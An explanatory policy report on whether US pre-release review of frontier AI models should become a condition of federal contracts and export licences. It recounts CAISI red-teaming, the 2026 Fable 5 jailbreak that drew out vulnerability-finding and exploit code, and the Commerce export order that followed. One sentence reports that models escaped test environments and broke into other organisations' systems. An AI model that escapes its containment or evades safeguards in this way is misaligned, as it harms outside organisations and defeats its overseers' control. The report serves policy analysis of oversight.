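# Pre-release review of AI models as a condition of federal contracts and export approval

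## Pre-release review, federal purchasing and export licensing: the basics

Pre-release review is the testing of an AI model by a government or government-approved testers before the developer releases it. In the United States, developers take part voluntarily. The federal government also buys AI products from these developers and licenses the export of sensitive goods and technology, and it could use either power to press them to take part. A rule that did so would be a market access condition, meaning that a developer would have to complete review before it could sell to federal agencies or serve users abroad. Some people in AI policy want such a rule, some want review to stay voluntary, and others think that only Congress should decide. The proposal combines three procedures that developed separately and use different terms.

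### What a reviewer does with an unreleased model

The main federal reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. By the end of September 2026, NIST had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The office's agreements with developers predate the new name. According to its home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, a much narrower set than all the risks a model could pose.

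The developer gives evaluators access to a model before its public release and frequently supplies a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement. Many dangerous requests to a released model go unanswered, either because its developer trained it to refuse or because a classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the conversation, blocks the answer. A tester who sees only refused or blocked requests learns little about what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

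Evaluators then measure what the model can do. NIST's recruitment page, *Careers at CAISSI*, describes the teams that do this work. The cyber team tests how well a model finds software vulnerabilities, writes exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and automates the steps of an attack. Some of these tests are automated, and in others a human expert works with the model. The chemistry and biology team tests whether a model can predict and design biological molecules. Another team works with developers on pre-release evaluations and looks for ways to score partial progress on hard tasks. Partial scores matter because a pass-or-fail test shows no progress until the model passes, and a warning may then come too late to be much use.

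Evaluators test safeguards separately, by trying to get past them in the version of the model the developer plans to release. This is called red-teaming, and a method that succeeds is called a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one particular behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company also wrote that it doubted any developer could yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. A reviewer can therefore estimate how much effort an attack would take, but cannot certify that no attack will work.

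After testing, CAISI gives its findings to the developer and writes reports, briefings and memos for officials elsewhere in government. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model. The public may see none of this. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the early agreements with developers did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

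### CAISI's agreements with developers

Those agreements date back to August 2024, when the office, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return.

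On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing partnerships. A spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026) that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, bringing the total to five companies. The newer agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Microsoft signed an agreement with the British institute at the same time. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft described the shared work as testing its frontier models, assessing safeguards and helping to reduce risks to national security and public safety.

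By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's total does not separate tests done before release from those done after, so outsiders cannot tell from it how many models were reviewed before release. CAISI also assesses foreign models that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it needs no agreement with the developer to do so.

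Participation remained voluntary in the autumn of 2026. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, added a voluntary review of up to 30 days for models with the strongest cyber capabilities. CAISI formally reports to the director of NIST, but in November *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

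### How a federal purchase runs

An agency begins a purchase by deciding what it needs and publishing a solicitation, which states the requirement, the contract terms and how the agency will judge offers. Suppliers then submit offers. A contracting officer, the official authorized to sign for the government, checks that a supplier is eligible. The supplier must normally have registered in the federal contractor database, must not be banned from federal work, and must be "responsible", a legal term that covers its finances, past performance and integrity. The agency compares the offers using the criteria it announced and awards the contract.

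After the award, contract clauses can require a supplier to protect data, report security incidents or open its records to inspection, and a supplier that breaks them can lose the contract. An agency could ask for a completed pre-release review in the solicitation, make it a condition of eligibility, or use a contract clause to extend the requirement to models the supplier releases later.

Agencies do not always go through the whole sequence, because they can order from contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, has already negotiated. A term that GSA puts in such a contract can therefore apply to purchases across much of the government at once.

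Several bodies write the rules:

- Congress passes the statutes, including those that require competition. Under one of them, the Procurement Act of 1949, the president can set purchasing policy.
- The Defense Department, GSA and the space agency NASA jointly issue the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, coordinates purchasing policy and sends agencies instructions on how to apply it.
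- Individual agencies add supplements of their own. They can also adopt a class deviation, which is an authorised departure from the standard rules for a whole category of contracts.

Cybersecurity is an example of how these layers work together. In 2002 Congress passed a law on the security of federal information systems, including those that contractors run, and assigned the technical standards to NIST. The executive branch then used purchasing rules to make suppliers follow them. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, proposed the same route for AI. He put federal contract awards at more than $760 billion a year, but AI awards in 2022 came to only $3.3 billion. The current AI total would presumably matter more to a developer deciding whether to accept a condition, although people quote the larger figure when they discuss the government's buying power.

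Federal buyers already test AI models, though usually for purposes other than pre-release review. GSA runs USAi, a platform that, according to GSA, lets government employees explore AI models before making purchasing decisions. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help GSA develop ways to measure performance, security and functionality in everyday government work. NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), uses "pre-deployment assessments" to mean assessments made before an agency puts a model to use, by which time the developer may have been selling it to the public for months.

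### How an export licence runs

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of civilian goods and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

An exporter first looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a classification number. For example, 3A090 covers certain advanced chips used for AI. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the classification and the destination, so the same product may need a licence for one country but not another. The buyer or the intended use can also trigger a licence requirement, even for a product not on the list. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, have no entry of their own. A Biden-era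 rule would have created one, but BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts.

If an export requires a licence, the exporter checks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for exports that meet stated terms. If no exception applies, the exporter sends BIS an application naming the item, the recipient and the intended use. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, then approves the application, approves it with conditions or denies it. Under the regulations, an application must normally be resolved or referred to the president within 90 days, although some delays do not count towards that limit.

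BIS can also impose a new licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking, by sending it an is-informed letter that specifies the transaction covered. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), noted that BIS was using these letters more often and had sent one to the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China.

When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. For example, an engineer in Texas who gives controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa has, under this rule, exported them to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Lawyers disagree about whether letting someone use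 an AI model over the internet is an export.

### Conditions on selling, on serving foreigners and on release

Requiring review for sales to the government affects only developers that want federal customers. A developer that skipped review could still offer its model to everyone else, at home and abroad. Requiring review before a developer could serve foreigners would close the overseas market to those that skipped it. If the requirement covered deemed exports, it would also cut off foreign persons living in the United States, but American users would keep their access. If release itself required a licence, a developer without one could not offer its model to anyone. Executive Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking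 Government Review of AI Models*.

A restriction on serving foreigners can work much like a licence requirement for release if the developer cannot tell which of its users are foreign. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for every user because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after more than two weeks in which Americans could not use it either.

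Nationality is hard to check because ordinary accounts do not record it. A developer can block most traffic from a country by network address or billing details, but neither can distinguish a French student in Ohio from her American roommate. Business customers make checking harder. Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that many people reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or through automated agents that pass requests along. The developer may never learn who sent the original request.

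Anthropic had already released the models, and government testers had already worked on them, before the June order, so the order was not a review condition. But a rule barring foreign access until review was complete would raise the same difficulty. A developer that could not tell foreign users from domestic ones would have to withhold the model from everyone until the review ended, so the export rule would in effect make any release depend on the review.

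That outcome is not inevitable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) attributed Anthropic's difficulty to short notice, so a developer with months to prepare might build nationality checks, though these would place some burden on it and its customers. Compliance is also easier when the customers are few and known. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for named organisations and their foreign employees. The letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, listed the organisations in an annex, so Anthropic could restore their access without checking the nationality of the general public. Preparation would not help with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Once the developer posts the file, people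 in every country can copy it, so the only way to keep it from foreigners is not to publish it.

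## What the government did in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government set up a voluntary review process. Within weeks it held back the newest models of two companies, one by order and the other by request. None of the published documents makes a completed review a condition of a federal contract or an export licence. The closest is a Commerce Department letter of 26 June, which eased a licence requirement and recorded the developer's promise to work with the government on future releases.

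### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, after postponing a signing in May. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had called for 90 days of access to a model before release, compared with 30 in the final version.

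*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three bodies 60 days, until 1 August, to build the process: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Their first job was to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

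Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building crosses that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government also jointly choose trusted partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

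The order counts the 30 days back from the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, though press summaries usually describe the period as 30 days before release. The public would get the model later, after the partners had used it for a while, and the order doesn't set a length for that stage.

CAISI has only a small formal part in the new process. The three bodies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the NSA director decides which models are covered. The process deals only with cyber capabilities, while CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers.

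The order has no rule for what happens if testers find something alarming. A developer could read the findings and release the model anyway, or never take part. Section 3(c) confirms this by disclaiming mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises, and a later clause preserves the powers that other laws give to federal agencies. The order therefore left the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, and it mentions neither federal contracts nor export licences.

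### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, Commerce used those powers against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Some accounts confuse Mythos 5 with Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) compares OpenAI's own new model with Mythos Preview.

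Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government did not publish its order at the time. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times in Nigeria ran its story as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before it exported either model to "any destination worldwide" or gave access to any "foreign person". The requirement covered deemed exports and would last until further notice. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

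The order formally required a licence, which Anthropic could have applied and waited for. But the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday and took effect at once. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models that night. Anthropic described the order as covering every "foreign national", a wider group than the "foreign persons" of the export regulations. If Lutnick used "foreign persons" in its usual legal sense, the order did not apply to lawful permanent residents, though they lost access along with everyone else.

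The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed their warning to officials, according to Tech Policy Press.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI czar. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

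Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its 12 June statement, it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities were minor, already known and could be found by other public models. It did not mention any earlier request to withdraw Fable 5.

In its account of 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that every one it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, and the order took one model off the market while other models that could do the same stayed on sale. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial interest in the result.

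Congress wanted to see the government's evidence. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They understood the order to be an is-informed letter, and they asked:

- who had tested the model, and whether other models had the same capability;
- whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily before the order, and how much time it had;
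- what the company would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide;
- whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers, or planned to.

The last question mattered because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Those reports made it harder to tell whether Commerce was applying a general standard or singling out one company.

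### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. The company trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. Government testers at CAISI evaluated both the new safeguards and the ones in place when Commerce acted and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

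The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when Lutnick's letter released Mythos 5 to named organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to the model. The letter did not mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable. Foreign governments and companies still did not know when they would get access, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

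Lutnick's letter also referred to "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In export control, diversion means a product reaches someone other than the intended user. Semafor had reported that US officials were worried about Mythos going to partners with close links to China, so the jailbreak may not have been their only concern.

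In the same letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". This passage comes closest to tying export permission to review. But in the text that Semafor published, Lutnick did not make the permission depend on a completed review or say what would happen if Anthropic released a later model without one. Anthropic still had a strong reason to keep its promise, because it had just lost its two newest models for two weeks.

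Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as CyberScoop reported. A licensing authority would use the word "approve", but the government had formally only removed its own restriction.

Anthropic published a list of commitments the same day. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. It also said it would assign technical staff to work with the evaluators, provide computing power for their tests and tell officials about significant jailbreaks. The company said these steps were partly existing practice and partly new, and described them as a move towards a voluntary industry standard.

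It had also started to draft a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. In June, companies and officials had no agreed scale, so they had no agreed point at which a jailbreak justified recalling a model.

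### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

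OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of the partial Mythos release, it opened a preview of the three GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies. It had been briefing officials for a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, so the two accounts differ on whether officials could veto a customer.

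OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with the position of Anthropic, which had no choice. No published order compelled OpenAI to cooperate, but Commerce had cut off a competitor's models two weeks earlier, which must have made the request harder to refuse. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability" but objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

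Officials were improvising because the classified benchmark was not due until August, so OpenAI had no settled government threshold to check the model against. Sol, the most powerful version, fell short of the "critical" level for cyber risk by OpenAI's own measure. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the parts of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might combine a model with other tools.

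Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration cleared the wider launch on 7 July, after further testing by CAISI. OpenAI set the public release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. This wait was well under the 30 days in the executive order, but it was in addition to the month of briefings.

### The unpublished framework

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. Four days later Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". Technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. This suggests that they saw a link between safety measures and government business, though no published rule linked the two.

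The White House had still not published the framework in September, when a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for its release. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups argued that members of Congress needed to see the framework while writing their own rules for frontier AI, and that a government reviewing AI models also needs public oversight.

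Keeping the cyber benchmark classified makes sense because the test material could help attackers. The reason for keeping the terms of a voluntary arrangement secret is less clear. Without them, outsiders cannot tell what the companies agreed to, what happens when a test goes badly, or whether the framework mentions contracts or export licences. Section 3(c) makes a mandatory condition on release unlikely, but it does not mention purchasing.

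### The White House accord and its deadlines

In the autumn the administration turned to the companies' own controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology, according to *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026).

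Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

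On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

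The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it owns. The White House then published the deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in full in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Layer of control | What the companies agreed to in September | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent models from getting into other systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
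| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

None of these layers is a government test, and a company can release a model before any of them is finished. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan pointed out that the auditors have no set deadline. The accord also sets no penalty for missing a deadline, in either federal contracts or export licences.

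Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers that had testing agreements with CAISI in May, while Microsoft had one but did not sign the accord. The companies' last deadline is about two weeks before the task force's 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027.

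## The case for making review a condition of contracts and exports

Most supporters of a market access condition back only part of the idea, and those who mention both contracts and exports usually present them as options.

### Who supports which part

Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, said in CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment* that it was unresolved whether Congress would link review to "procurement eligibility, export approvals, or both". He did not recommend any of these options.

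*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a contract clause that would bar suppliers from publishing a sufficiently advanced model until reviewers had deemed it safe. It also describes using emergency economic powers to require US developers to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The memo surveys what the law might allow and concludes that full oversight would need new legislation. The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* also lists contracts and emergency powers on a "menu" of ideas that need further vetting.

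Americans for Responsible Innovation gave the clearest endorsement of the contract condition in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). In May the group urged President Trump to consider awarding federal contracts only to developers that had completed an evaluation and received "a greenlight for release". It did not ask for an export condition. Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), called for binding standards set by statute and included neither condition.

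### The government as a cautious buyer

An agency that runs a model on its own systems may expose government data and operations to the model's mistakes. Supporters say the agency should not rely on the developer's word that the model is safe. Congress has already accepted this reasoning for the Pentagon. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, with more scrutiny for riskier uses (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The act also requires the Pentagon to apply AI security practices to its contractors.

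The Pentagon's experience with cybersecurity shows why a buyer might want to check for itself. Schoemaker recounts that the Pentagon first let suppliers vouch for their own compliance. A 2019 audit of nine contractors then found that they lacked many required security controls, including some of the most basic. His proposal for AI would reserve costly audits for riskier systems, and it does not cover exports.

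Few agencies could test a frontier model themselves. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman 2026) points out that agency buyers usually lack the expertise, test environments and classified threat information. A central reviewer could test each model once for all agencies. It might also find dangers the developer missed, because the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate, as OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* acknowledges.

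But these are reasons to test a model before the government uses it, which an agency could do months after the public release. To justify review before release, supporters need to show that a model can endanger the country even if no agency buys it, for example because attackers can use it against government networks. Americans for Responsible Innovation made that broader argument in May, citing the national security risks that Claude Mythos had revealed.

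### What a buyer can demand

The government needs legal authority to make a developer submit its model as a regulator, but as a buyer it can set terms and let the supplier decide whether to accept them. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of federal contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners, which include detailed reporting requirements for ozone-depleting chemicals. The institute thought courts would probably uphold a presidential order adding safety conditions to AI contracts, although the extent of the president's authority is disputed.

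Tillipman, a procurement law scholar who criticizes how the government is using its power as a buyer, argues that the order's promise of voluntary review can be sincere because "procurement, not a licensing mandate, supplies the compulsion". Federal buyers already use contracts to influence AI models. The Department of Energy treats compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles as material to whether a supplier can win a contract and get paid.

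This argument applies to contracts but not to exports, because a developer that refuses an export condition loses sales to foreign customers rather than business the government was offering. The case for the export condition therefore depends on showing that foreign access to an unreviewed model threatens national security.

### A known path instead of emergency orders

The June shutdown of Fable 5 gave supporters their best practical argument. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that a company can plan for the cost of a scheduled 30-day review, while an emergency order can cause losses with no clear upper limit. He expects the review to add little delay because it would run largely alongside the developer's own testing. One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business.

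In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that the government responded very differently to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in capability. In his view, the White House already has the final say over releases, so mandatory vetting would set rules for a power it already holds. The law firm HSF Kramer also questioned how voluntary pre-release review was, given that export controls had followed it.

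Both Rasser and Sexton want Congress to create the review process, and neither proposes tying it to contracts or export licences. Their argument also has a gap when applied to such a condition, because a review requirement makes government action more predictable for developers only if it limits what the government can do afterwards. Government testers had worked on Fable 5 before its release, and the Commerce Department restricted it anyway. Rasser would set limits in law by placing the burden of proof on the government and letting a restriction lapse if officials missed their deadlines. A contract clause or licence exception would need similar limits on later orders.

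### Acting before Congress does

Americans for Responsible Innovation said its contract condition would make oversight "immediately enforceable". An agency could add a review term to its next solicitation, and BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter. Statutes usually take longer, even after they pass. The 2026 defence act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish its assessment framework and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, and developers will release many new models before then.

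Rules that an administration can adopt quickly are also easy for the next one to drop. The group recognised this in the same letter and urged the president to work with Congress on a permanent law, so its contract condition is best read as a stopgap.

### Six ways to design the condition

The designs below run from weakest to strongest. They differ in how much business a developer risks losing by refusing review or getting a bad result.

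| Design | What the developer must do | Who decides | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in bid scoring | Show that the model went through review, if it wants the extra credit | Agency officials who score the offers | The offer gets less credit but can still win |
| Disclosure of review results | Give the findings to the agency that is buying | The agency | The agency asks for fixes, limits how its staff use the model or buys another |
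| Eligibility for particular uses | Submit the model for tests suited to a sensitive use | A senior official at the agency | The agency cannot use the model for that purpose but can use it for others |
| Eligibility for the whole company | Complete review of every covered model before release, including those it does not sell to the government | The reviewer clears each model, and contracting officers check the clearance | The company cannot win new contracts until it fixes or withholds the model |
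| Export licence exception for reviewed models | Complete review if it wants to export without an individual licence | BIS, relying on the reviewer's findings | The developer must apply for a licence |
| Licence requirement for all other models | Complete review or obtain a licence before serving any foreign user | BIS, after consulting other departments | BIS denies the licence or attaches conditions |

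Tillipman argues that even scoring credit can change developers' behaviour before anyone announces a mandate, and that what starts as an advantage can become a minimum requirement. Once most bidders have the credit, a developer without it is at a disadvantage.

Under the current process, a developer required to disclose the findings of a review might not have them, because Executive Order 14409 has officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The agency would probably have to get the findings from the reviewer, with protection for trade secrets and classified details.

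The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, shows what a rule for particular uses might look like. Before the Pentagon could deploy AI for uses such as lethal targeting or cyber operations, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that realistic testing and a legal review were complete. The bill would also add a contract clause requiring developers to report the theft of model weights within 72 hours and dangerous new behaviour within seven days. Its testing rules apply to military deployment, so a developer could still release the model to the public first.

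Setting the scope of review by use is difficult. The 2026 defence act defines a major AI system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, but Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer.

BIS could offer a licence exception for reviewed models where it already requires a licence for certain models or destinations. The strongest design would create a general licence requirement, so that every covered model needed either a review or a licence before it reached foreign users.

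Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rescinded Biden-era rule on model weights would have required developers to get authorisation to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, with an exception for some companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the wider scheme as giving access to those that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". A new rule could instead require a completed review. However, the old rule covered the export of weights, not online use.

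### What should follow a bad result

A developer that only has to complete a review, not pass it, can keep its contracts even if the findings are alarming. Americans for Responsible Innovation's "greenlight" requires the developer to pass, which gives the reviewer power over the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an intermediate proposal. CAISI evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by its deadline.

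If passing is required, the penalty should depend on the problem. Rasser proposes four levels of response:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer fixes it and monitors for more.
- If the model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer restricts access and keeps better logs.
- If the model has a high-risk capability and users can bypass its safeguards, the government imposes temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them.
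- An acute threat to national security triggers an emergency order and a classified review.

A contract could use the same scale. An agency might set a deadline for a fix, suspend sensitive uses or stop placing orders, and terminate the contract only as a last resort. An export licence could limit access to known customers, much as Commerce did when it let named organisations use Mythos 5 again.

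The scale alone would not have settled the June dispute, because Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bypass would have put it at the lowest level and David Sacks's account would have put it near the top. Someone without a stake in the outcome therefore has to decide how serious a problem is.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would make the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme, divides the work in the same way. The federation objects to the NSA director both setting the threshold and applying it. Its proposal would strengthen the voluntary process but would not make contracts or exports depend on the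 result.

Time limits matter too, because a temporary restriction without a deadline can be ruinous. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Rasser would allow 72 hours for an emergency review and require a full written decision within 30 days.

### From one product to the whole company

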